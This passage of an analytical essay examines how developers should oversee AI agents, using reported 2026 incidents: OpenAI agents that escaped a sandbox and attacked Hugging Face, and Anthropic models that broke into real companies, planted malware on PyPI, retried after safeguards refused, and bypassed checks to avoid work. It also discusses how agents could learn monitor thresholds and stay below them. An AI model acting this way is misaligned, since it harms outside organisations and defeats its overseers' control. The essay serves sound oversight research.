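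OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The breach began early on 11 July, so the page would probably have come on 9 July or early on 10 July. That would have been very useful, but it was still after the restart and weeks after the first board appeared. OpenAI's claim supports reading the agents' reasoning during evaluations, but it is little evidence about adding up weak signals from different teams. The page might not have stopped the run, either. The on-call staff had let a run continue on 27 June, although under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule they would have had to show that the alarm was false.

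The finding is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood. The company says it used hindsight to make the monitors in its retrospective reviews better at detecting this kind of behaviour, but it does not say whether the system in its "more than a day" claim had the same advantage. It also does not say how often that system would have paged people about harmless runs. This matters because a monitor that paged people every hour would also have paged them before the breach, whether or not it had detected anything.

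The signals that people noticed raise the same difficulty. In hindsight, it is easy to pick out those of late May, 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary that they "should have". The company probably also dealt with strange notes, network scans and outages in those months that led to nothing serious, but the public record does not show how many. It found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during the training of several models, and it has not linked all of those cases to an attack. Other developers' figures do not help with an estimate. CTech quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training and evaluation.

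In July, using the board was a much better warning sign than cheating. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents that week, about 2% of them attacked Hugging Face, compared with 58% of those that used the board. This difference is partly because agents organised the attack on the board and the investigators studied only agents that had used it. The part of Artifactory that held the board also contained about 18.8 million other entries, and the vast majority of these seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on their tasks. An overseer who gave weight to every sign of cheating would have reached any reasonable alarm level almost at once and learned little about which agents might attack another company.

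How well an accumulation rule would have worked depends heavily on how often such signals occur when nothing serious is wrong. Suppose a company has 200 projects and pauses any project that produces three serious signals within six weeks, as the agents on Artifactory did. If harmless signals arrive independently and at a steady rate, the company can expect these false alarms in a six-week period:

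| Harmless signals per project in six weeks | Chance of three or more | Projects paused wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8% | 16 |
| 3 | 58% | 115 |

The rule would clearly be worth adopting in the first case but would halt most of the company's research in the last. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row is closest to the truth.

To find out, OpenAI would need a dated list of every comparable signal from, say, January to July, including staff reports and alerts that responders dismissed. It would also need to know how many runs and shared servers it was watching, because ten signals in 20 runs is a much higher rate than ten in 2,000. People who don't know which entries came before the attack should then decide which signals count and how much weight to give each, to avoid repeating the mistake de Berk's investigators made.

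Once the list, weights and alarm level were fixed, OpenAI could replay the whole period and measure how often the rule would have called for a pause, how long before the attack it would first have done so, and how much work each false alarm would have interrupted. It could test its current monitor the same way, on both ordinary evaluations and the records of the attack.

One success on the Hugging Face case would still prove little, so the rule would also have to be tested on incidents that nobody used to design it. More such incidents keep appearing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported further cases in September, and OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders found them. Some signals that OpenAI dismissed as harmless may therefore have been signs of real incidents, so investigators would need to re-examine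 a random sample of dismissed alerts before counting them as false alarms.

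## Setting the point at which to act

By replaying its records, OpenAI could learn how often a rule would have called for a pause, and how early. It would still have to decide whether those pauses were worthwhile, which depends on how much harm a needless pause would cause and how much a justified one would prevent.

### The threshold

Suppose an overseer has added up the evidence and puts the probability that an agent is misbehaving at p. Let c be the cost of a needless intervention and L the loss that a justified one averts. If she steps in, she can expect to save pL and to lose (1 − p)c. She should therefore act when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as

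p > c/(c + L).

Suppose an agent would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody stopped it. Pausing it does 1 unit of harm through delay and staff time, whether or not the pause was necessary. So c is 1 and L is 999, and she should pause the agent when p is above 0.1%. Withdrawing the model from use does 100 units of harm, so c is 100, L is 900, and the threshold rises to 10%.

Pauses at a threshold of 0.1% break even, though the threshold may seem far too low. Of 1,000 agents that only just reach it, about 999 will be innocent. Pausing them does 999 units of harm in total, which is exactly as much as pausing the one guilty agent prevents.

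Legal scholars have used the same reasoning since the late 1960s to explain why courts demand more proof in some cases than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. In an ordinary civil case the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. For overseers of AI agents, a needless pause is usually much less bad than a missed attack, so their thresholds can be far below 50%.

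The overseer has to count everyone's losses, because a developer that counts only its own will set L too low and act too late. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on another company, whereas only OpenAI would have borne the losses from pausing the tests.

### The value of waiting

Besides acting now or doing nothing, the overseer could keep watching and step in if the agent attempts something unmistakably wrong. Suppose she would catch such an attempt in time with probability q. Her expected loss from waiting is then about p(1 − q)L, because she loses L only if the agent is misbehaving and she fails to stop it. Her expected loss from acting now is still (1 − p)c.

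If p is 10%, L is 1,000 and c is 20, the expected loss from acting now is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The expected loss from waiting is 100 × (1 − q), which is less than 18 when q is above 82%.

That is harder than it sounds, because a monitor has to flag the attempt, someone has to respond before the damage is done, and the response has to work. If these steps succeed 95%, 90% and 95% of the time, q is about 81%, and she should act now.

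The same comparison gives a new threshold. She should act when

p > c/(c + (1 − q)L).

With c at 20 and L at 1,000, the threshold depends on q as follows:

| Chance of catching an attempt in time (q) | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The catch rule and the suspicion rule therefore conflict less than they seem to. An overseer who is almost certain to stop any attempt can ignore all but overwhelming suspicion, which in practice means following the catch rule. But an overseer who would probably miss an attempt should act on slight suspicion.

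In the tests that went wrong in 2026, q seems to have been close to zero. Anthropic did not discover the April break-ins until late July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. These cases are a poor guide to oversight in general, since developers have less reason to publicise attempts they stopped. Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, should raise q considerably for the kinds of escape it recognises.

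### What the formulas leave out

The overseer can also often look more closely before deciding. With the same figures, suppose a check would reliably show whether the agent was misbehaving before it could do any harm, at a loss of 2. That is much less than the loss of 18 from acting now, and less than the loss from waiting unless q is above 98%. Few checks are that good, but even an imperfect one may be worth running first.

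A catch can also be valuable because it gives the developer evidence and an example to learn from. If a catch were worth 100 in the earlier example, waiting would be better whenever q was above about 75%, rather than 82%.

Intervening may prevent less harm than the overseer expects. After the July outage, OpenAI's responders blocked the agents' known route to administrator control and rebuilt the server, but agents were back on the internet by the end of 8 July. Intervening can also change how the agent behaves afterwards. In Redwood Research's post on deploying known schemers, Buck Shlegeris suggests that a scheming model may attack very rarely at first, but may attack more often and hide more of its abilities if it learns its developer has caught it.

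c, L and q are all guesses. When L is much larger than c, the threshold is close to c/L, so an overseer who overestimates L tenfold will set the threshold about ten times too low. But she needs only a rough figure. If she doesn't know whether L is 1,000 or 10,000 times c, her threshold is between 0.01% and 0.1%, and a suspicion of 1% is enough to act on in either case.

### A scale of responses

An overseer who can choose between several measures should compare each one with the next mildest, and not just with doing nothing. Suppose again that the agent would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody intervened. Milder measures are cheaper but prevent less of it:

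| Measure | Cost | Harm averted | Better than the measure above it if p is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the session and ask the user | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| End the run and cut off the agent's access | 10 | 800 | 3% |
| Pause every run of the model | 50 | 940 | 29% |
| Withdraw the model | 100 | 1,000 | 83% |

Ending the run, for example, costs 9 more than pausing the session and averts another 300 units of harm. It is worth the extra cost when 300p is greater than 9, that is, when p is above 3%.

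If the only alternative were to do nothing, withdrawing the model would be worthwhile at 10%. But pausing every run averts most of the harm with half the downside, so withdrawal is worthwhile only at 83%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how good mild measures raise the threshold for severe ones. If developers have already taken the milder steps, this supports Redwood's view that they should be extremely confident before they treat something as a catch.

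A measure is mild only if the overseer can and does reverse it. If a pause has no end date and nobody is assigned to review it, it may be as severe as a withdrawal. Each measure should therefore have a deadline by which someone either lifts it or moves to the next step.

An overseer should also need less evidence to act in some settings than in others. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Suppose the base rate of misbehavior is one in 100,000 with those protections and one in 1,000 without them, and the overseer ends a run when the probability of misbehavior reaches 1%. She then needs signals that are together about 1,000 times as probable from a misbehaving agent as from an innocent one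 if the protections are in place, but only about ten times as probable if they are not.

### Arguments for waiting

Most suspicions are false, and every false alarm takes up somebody's time. The threshold already accounts for this, so when false alarms are frequent, using a less disruptive response is often better than raising the threshold. For example, an automated check that no user notices can run on much weaker evidence than pausing the agent would require.

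False alarms also do damage that the formula leaves out, because they lead people to stop taking alerts seriously. Suppose agents make 30 real attempts in a month. With a strict threshold, reviewers get 100 alerts, of which 20 are real, and they recognise 95% of the real ones, or 19. With a looser threshold, they get 2,000 alerts, of which 28 are real. If they now skim and recognise only 60% of the real ones, they will act on about 17, so the more sensitive system stops fewer attempts. An overseer can have software filter out the weakest alerts and ask a second person to re-examine a random sample of those that reviewers dismiss, but she still has to account for her reviewers' limited attention.

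Waiting may also produce evidence that persuades other people. If she stops an agent just after it has copied a password, anyone who wants to keep using the model can argue that the agent would never have logged in. This objection matters when she wants to withdraw the model, because colleagues and customers will resist, but it matters much less when she wants to pause one session, which she can do on her own authority.

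She may be able to let the agent continue somewhere it can do no harm. Shlegeris similarly suggests that after a model has attacked, its overseers can let it believe nobody noticed and supervise it closely, hoping it will reveal security holes it had kept to itself. A capable agent may notice the deception, though, just as the would-be robbers in the *Jackson* case noticed the FBI and drove off.

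### Arguments for acting early

The first attempt may succeed. An overseer who has never seen a model attack has little basis for estimating q, and practice attacks may not resemble the real one. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents escaped by combining weaknesses that nobody had known about. In the long term, the developer should get better at blocking dangerous actions, as people who favour waiting can reply, and this would also help against attacks that come without warning. But until the blocking works, q is low, and so is the threshold for acting.

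Slow sabotage may never produce a catch. If an agent does harm only by leaving slightly too many security flaws in its code, q is zero, and waiting brings no benefit while the damage grows. But p is hard to estimate, because a careless agent leaves the same flaws. An overseer can instead choose measures that help in either case, such as having another model recheck the code or giving the most sensitive work to someone else. She doesn't need to know whether the agent is malicious or careless until she considers something more drastic.

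An agent may also learn where the threshold is. Under a pure catch rule, it can then do as much harm as it likes, as long as no single act is unmistakable. A suspicion rule limits how much harm an agent can do in one run, but an agent that knows the limit can stay just below it in thousands of runs. Overseers can respond by keeping totals across runs and auditing unpredictably. They can also keep the rule's exact weights secret, but an agent may be able to infer them from which runs get interrupted. A sensible overseer would assume that a capable agent will eventually work out roughly where the threshold is, and would set it low enough that an agent staying below it can do little harm.

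### The gatecrashers

Acting on a probability can seem unfair, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about why. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed over the fence. If they sue a spectator chosen at random, there is a 50.1% probability that he did not pay, which seems to meet the civil standard of proof. Cohen thinks it would be plainly unjust for him to lose. The organisers could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, although they admit that 499 people have already paid.

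*The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) adds that once a court has held 502 spectators liable, at least one of them must be innocent. The organisers therefore knew that they had given a court a false impression at least once.

Similarly, an overseer who pauses 1,000 agents at the 0.1% threshold can be nearly sure that most of them are innocent. Yet few people would object if a shop withdrew 1,000 jars of baby food because one might contain glass. The objection to suing the spectators must therefore rest on something other than the number of mistakes.

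Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer an explanation based on incentives. An eyewitness's identification of a gatecrasher is sensitive to the truth, because she would probably have said something else if he had paid, whereas the attendance figures would have been the same. They argue that courts should care about this sensitivity because of its effect on incentives. Valuing it for its own sake would be perverse, they argue, because it would mean preferring a legal system that convicts more innocent people just because it bases its verdicts on knowledge. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and the court convicts on that figure alone, a spectator deciding whether to pay knows that he will lose in court either way, so the prospect of conviction gives him no reason to pay.

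This objection applies to only part of the case against an agent. Suppose we give one agent a 5% probability of misbehaving because 5% of similar models have misbehaved on the same task, and another the same probability because it has tried to reach several blocked addresses. The first figure is like the attendance count, since it would be 5% however well the agent behaved. The second depends on what the agent did, as does most of the evidence in accumulated suspicion, although the calculation always includes the base rate.

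The point about incentives also applies to AI agents that respond to them. A model that expects its overseers to stop it whatever it does has no incentive to obey the rules. Overseers should therefore use base rates to decide on general precautions, such as which tasks get internet access, and mostly use an agent's own conduct to decide whether to stop it.

### Adding up offences

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, thinks the gatecrasher puzzle misdescribes the law. Courts start with a particular act and ask whether the person did it, rather than whether he has done something wrong at some point. The organisers would therefore have to specify one of the 501 illegal entries, and the probability that this spectator made it is only 0.1%.

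He then questions whether the law should insist on this. Suppose a woman drives 130 miles in an hour and 45 minutes on a road with a limit of 65 miles an hour. Her average speed is over 74 miles an hour, so she must have been speeding at some point, but nobody can say where or when. Overseers are in much the same position with an agent whose security flaws look suspicious only when taken together.

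In *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, Harel and Porat propose that courts sometimes convict on this kind of reasoning. They imagine a man charged with pickpocketing and an unrelated rape, with a 90% probability that he is guilty of each. A court that requires 95% must acquit him of both, yet the probability that he is guilty of at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. Harel and Porat would convict him of one unspecified offence and sentence him for the lesser of the two. An earlier version, *Aggregating Probabilities across Offences in Criminal Law* (2008), uses four charges at 90% each, which leave only a 0.01% chance that the defendant is innocent of all four.

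As they point out, adding up probabilities can also lead to fewer convictions. If a court convicts someone of ten offences with 95% confidence in each, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the verdicts is wrong. A developer that has confirmed ten catches at that level should be almost certain that the model has misbehaved, but should not assume that all ten accounts are correct.

These figures hold only if the charges are independent. *On the Inadmissibility of the Aggregated Probabilities Principle*, a reply to the proposal, argues that correctly accounting for the links between offences would make the proposal impractical. If both of the 90% charges depend on whether the same witness is mistaken, they are either both true or both false, so the probability of at least one offence is still 90%.

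Scale is a further problem with AI models. A model may do a million runs, and if just 1,000 of them each have an independent 1% probability of being bad, the probability that at least one was bad is 99.996%. By that standard, almost any widely used model would be guilty. It is more useful for a developer to ask how often the model misbehaves and how serious the worst cases are, because misbehaving at least once would justify a drastic response only if a single instance were intolerable.

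Adding up charges can also change how offenders and witnesses behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) models a potential offender who has two opportunities to commit a crime, each with its own witness. Witnesses risk retaliation, especially if the court acquits. When punishment is severe and the court convicts on the probability of at least one crime, it ends up convicting only if both witnesses speak, so the offender commits at most one crime. But a witness who has seen a crime then knows that the other witness has probably seen nothing. She expects to be the only accuser, so she is less willing to come forward. Accusations become less informative, and the offender becomes more likely to commit that one crime.

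Software monitors do not fear retaliation, but the first part of the result could apply to an agent that knows how many warning signs its overseers will tolerate. The second part could apply to the overseers' staff, because an employee who has seen one strange message may not report it if she expects nobody else to report anything. A company that wants to combine weak signs has to make it safe and easy to report a single one.

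### Whether the objections apply to prevention

Much of the resistance to statistical proof is to using it for punishment, and Enoch and colleagues suggest that using it for precautions against harm may not raise the same objection. A person can reasonably avoid sandwiches from a deli with a bad record without knowing that today's are off. Employers also act on lower standards of proof than courts do. Pei and Strulovici note that firms routinely dismiss people who face several accusations, and Schauer's *Sanctions for Acts or Sanctions for Actors?* (2022) suggests that adding up weaker charges may be most useful outside the courts.

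Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, explains the difference by what follows a guilty verdict. The court stops looking for evidence and treats the defendant as guilty from then on. That is reasonable only if the probability of guilt is high enough for what is at stake and new evidence is unlikely to change it much. Probabilities based on group statistics often fail the second condition, because almost any fact about the individual can overturn them.

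An overseer pauses an agent because she doesn't yet know whether it has misbehaved, and she can lift the pause as soon as she learns more. She can therefore reasonably pause it even if one more fact might completely change the probability that it has. Withdrawing a model is much closer to a final decision, so she should first consider how easily new evidence could change her mind, as well as how high the probability is.

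Preventive measures can still do harm, though. US law usually requires more than the ordinary civil standard of proof before a court can commit someone to a hospital against their will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this intermediate standard might correspond to a probability of 75% to 80%. The standard is this high because the person loses their liberty. When an agent is paused, its user loses only some time and perhaps some money.

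Even when false alarms do little harm, they can affect some users unfairly. Bolinger objects to statistical evidence partly because it concentrates the risk of error on members of a group, who may be unable to leave it. If a monitor treats any work on software weaknesses as suspicious, legitimate security researchers will keep getting most of the needless pauses, however carefully they work. An overseer can reduce this unfairness by measuring false alarms separately for different kinds of users and giving people a quick way to get a pause lifted.

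Refusing to act on probabilities can also be unfair. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross argues that courts should sometimes hold defendants liable on statistics alone, because refusing to do so may be a serious injustice to the people harmed. His examples include lawsuits over dangerous drugs in which victims could not show which company had made the product they took. Owners of the systems that agents attack have a similar complaint, because they bear the loss if an overseer waits for proof and usually have no say in the decision.

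### Deadlines, rollbacks and dismissed flags

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, people who want an activity to continue must show in time that the alert is false. If they can't, because they are unsure or busy with something else, the rule calls for a pause. In May and June, agents had usually kept running while people worked out what the signals meant. By the formula, the new rule is sensible if the probability that an unresolved severe alert is real exceeds c/(c + L), which could be well below 1% for a short pause and a serious attack.

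However, an agent can do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI also allows its monitoring system up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after first detecting activity, so an hour could pass before anyone had to pause it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. For actions that fast, q is high only if software can block them. OpenAI says it is working towards tiered responses, with fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, and is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

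The 30-minute rule applies when the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. That is already strong evidence, so the rule is not quite a suspicion rule. The system analyzes the whole sequence of an agent's activity, so several weak signs in one run could trigger an alert. But OpenAI mentions no running total across runs or teams, which would have been needed to add up the signals before the Hugging Face attack.

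Anthropic acted on weaker evidence in February 2026, when it threw away three days of training because Claude Mythos Preview was writing odd disclaimers and notes to a nonexistent reviewer. Anthropic found that the model had picked up a general habit of writing such notes from training tasks that did mention a reviewer. It went back to a version of the model saved before the habit appeared and changed the tasks so that the model would not learn it again.

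The longer a developer waits to intervene in this way, the more training it has to discard. If Anthropic had waited a month for more damning evidence, it might have had to discard ten times as much. The benefit of stepping in was harder to judge, since a few odd notes do no harm, but a later experiment gives some idea of it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. An ordinary training run contains a much smaller share of such environments, so the behaviour Anthropic avoided would probably have been less severe. But the experiment shows that habits of cheating can lead to much worse behaviour than odd notes.

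In April, Anthropic took a more disruptive step and froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It was creating environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings, and let those back in only after someone had fixed them.

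That figure makes it harder to excuse Anthropic's reviewers for the flags they wrongly dismissed. Reviewers who handle alerts about agents get used to false ones because serious misbehaviour is so rare, but faulty environments were not rare. If 10% of environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, two flags in three will be right. A reviewer who assumes that a flag is probably a false alarm will then usually be wrong.

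## Testing a suspected case by running the model again

A reviewer who is unsure about a flag after reading the trajectory can gather more evidence by running the model again. If the developer has kept the right records, she can restore the model to the point just before the suspicious action and rerun it as often as she likes, with or without changes. Researchers call this resampling, and it is one of the main tools of incrimination, which, despite its name, means gathering further evidence about a particular action to judge whether it was deliberate or innocent.

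### Counting repeats

An agent repairing a billing report found a payroll password and, against the rules, used it to log in. The investigator restarts the agent from the step before the login. If it logs in again in 14 of 20 reruns, the first login was not a fluke, and the model is disposed to do this in this situation.

Suppose instead that the agent never logs in during the reruns. As with a clean set of random audits, this only limits how high the true rate can be. After 20 clean, independent reruns, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 14%, because (1 − 0.14)²⁰ is about 5%. An agent that broke into payroll in one run out of ten would be a serious problem, yet it would pass this test 12% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean reruns.

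An act that recurs in, say, 2 of 300 reruns is harder to interpret. It may have been an accident, or the original run may have contained a rare trigger that the replay lost, such as a message on a website that has since changed. If the investigator finds the trigger and restores it, the act should become common. The agent may also misbehave rarely on purpose, to avoid detection, and the investigator has no simple test for that. An agent that attacks at one opportunity in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of behaving well in all of 100 reruns, and so does an agent that has accidents at the same rate.

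The rate also depends on where she restarts the run. If the agent usually logs in when she restarts it after it has copied the password, but rarely does when she restarts it from the beginning of the job, copying the password was probably the decisive step. Wherever she restarts it, she is measuring only what the model does in this job, and it may behave quite differently in others.

The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists what developers must save to make investigations of this kind possible: at least the full message history and snapshots of the agent's files. If the agent used live websites, another language model may have to simulate them, which makes the replay less faithful.

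### Replacing an action without investigating it

Developers can also use resampling as a defence. When a monitor flags an action, their software can discard it, ask the model for another and run that instead. Research on AI control has found that this can reduce the harm from an untrustworthy agent, because an agent that attacks only occasionally will usually produce something harmless the second time.

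When software replaces a suspicious action by running the model again, nobody learns whether the original was an attempted attack unless someone audits it. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 actions, ten of which are attacks, and the agent would attack 5% of the time if rerun in those ten situations. Replacing all 1,000 actions would avert nine or ten of the attacks, so the developer would see a good safety record and not know that the agent was dangerous. If people audited a random 100 of the discarded actions, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one attack. The software should therefore save each discarded action, along with everything an investigator would need to rerun it.

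### Finding the reason

As with the deleted backups, a high repeat rate does not show why the model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts an act as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The models were confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown, and the behaviour disappeared once researchers told them that allowing the shutdown came first.

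*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a two-step method. The investigator reads the model's written reasoning for possible explanations of its behavior, then changes the situation to see which explanation predicts what the model does. Since nobody can look up the true motive, the researchers rely on several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

Aditya and Gerson give a good example of the second step. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company, and left it a document showing that the main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with something mundane. When they removed only the ethical content, the rate fell to 35%, a much larger drop than any other single change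 produced. It took several changes together to reduce the rate to about 3%.

But ethics explained only part of the behavior. The model gave the warning 88% of the time when the email was going to the company's board, but only 23% when it was going to a regulator, who could have acted on it. The model's own explanations helped little, because it endorsed many motives at once and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect.

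Even a careful investigation may answer only part of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, had to commit a small change to a program, but existing errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs it bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When researchers asked what someone else should do in the same position, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. Both results suggest that it was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut. They found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove, but it may have recognised the test.

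### Four break-ins

The fullest investigation of this kind so far concerns Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. In all four, a model was taking a capture-the-flag test, which requires breaking into a fictional target and retrieving a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. It had not told them which systems they were allowed to attack.

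Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious software on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. It spent most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the software within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. One of them leaked a security company's login details, which the model used to get into the company's database.

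An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target on the internet, tested whether that internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system belonging to an unrelated company. Eventually the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

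Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' details and deleted an account.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times in all, but the command for doing so didn't work. It broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

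### The July reading and the September correction

On 30 July, Anthropic reported on the first three incidents, before it had found the fourth. It judged them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems they met were simulated. Opus 4.7 was the only model that kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. The research model, the newest of the three, decided to stop, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

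By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and acted recklessly, but it had not established how much they knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, revised the July interpretation. The company now thought that Mythos 5 and the research model had read evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It was most worried about Mythos 5. It also admitted that its claims about Claude's beliefs had been too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed.

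### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original run's actions had returned, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such a sign in only three cases, or 1%. So it could read the evidence correctly, but hardly ever did while pursuing the task.

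The gap probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies were asked the question directly, whereas the original model's reasoning didn't address it for 27% of the results. The copies also saw each result without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the original model a fair reason for some doubt, but hardly enough to dismiss hundreds of signs to the contrary.

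In an experiment that bears more directly on motive, the investigators returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and edited the preceding output to make it clearer that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45% of reruns, about the same rate as before. If it had attacked because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

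The belief did matter when the model was given no room for doubt. When the investigators added a line saying outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop, when a serious possibility of harm should have been enough.

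Reminders worked, but not for long. The investigators inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model continued the behavior partly because it was already doing it, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. So an instruction given at the start of a long job may have little effect by the end, even if the agent never decides to ignore it.

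The investigators also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the malicious software, more than 1,000 actions later, it almost never did. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions only 7% of the time.

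Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, so none of this amounts to scheming. The closest legal idea to Mythos 5's conduct is recklessness, which means going ahead despite being aware of a serious risk. The conduct doesn't fit neatly into either of the essay's two categories, because the model neither clearly knew that it was doing wrong nor made an innocent mistake.

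### A lucky stop and a question of permission

Resampling also undercut the most encouraging finding from July, which was based on a single run that happened to end well. When the investigators returned the research model to the point where it had recognised the real company and let it run for up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, independent of the other stretches, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and about a 90% chance within 400. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth.

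The investigators also tried telling the research model that it could end the task without losing marks if the environment was broken and it gave a valid reason. When they restarted it just after its target had gone down, it gave up within four turns every time. It seems to have attacked outsiders partly because nobody had told it that it could stop without a penalty.

Opus 4.7 responded to different changes. It already accepted that its target was real, so adding an official record of the company's website made almost no difference. It engaged with the target in 69% of reruns without the record and 67% with it. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading rather than attacking. An explicit prohibition in the user's message cut it to zero. The reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 cared about permission but had made almost no effort to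 check whether it had any, although in July it had looked like the model that knew its target was real and did not care.

In a limited number of tests, the investigators also saw that after a safeguard refused an action, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and hit the same safeguard again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack and went back to looking around. Mythos 5's retries are evidence of intent, as is Codex raising its own permissions.

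### Starting again from nothing

Reruns from the middle of a trajectory all share its history up to that point. Once a model has spent 1,000 actions attacking something, it may continue because the record in front of it is full of attacks. Running the same restart point 100 times reduces the effect of chance, but the investigator has to start from scratch to find out how the model would have behaved with a different history.

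Anthropic tested models in simulations that reproduced the main features of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos 5, did so in 21%, so Mythos 5 was an outlier and the rate did not fall steadily from older models to newer ones.

The contrast between models deserves more weight than the exact figures, because an automated auditor ran the simulations and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised every rate. Whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had written that the systems, or at least the people it was dealing with, were fake. This was true in the simulations, so investigators cannot easily use them to learn what a model does when it wrongly believes that nothing is real.

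A separate incident came closer to real reruns. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs (21%), which is far too often for a freak event.

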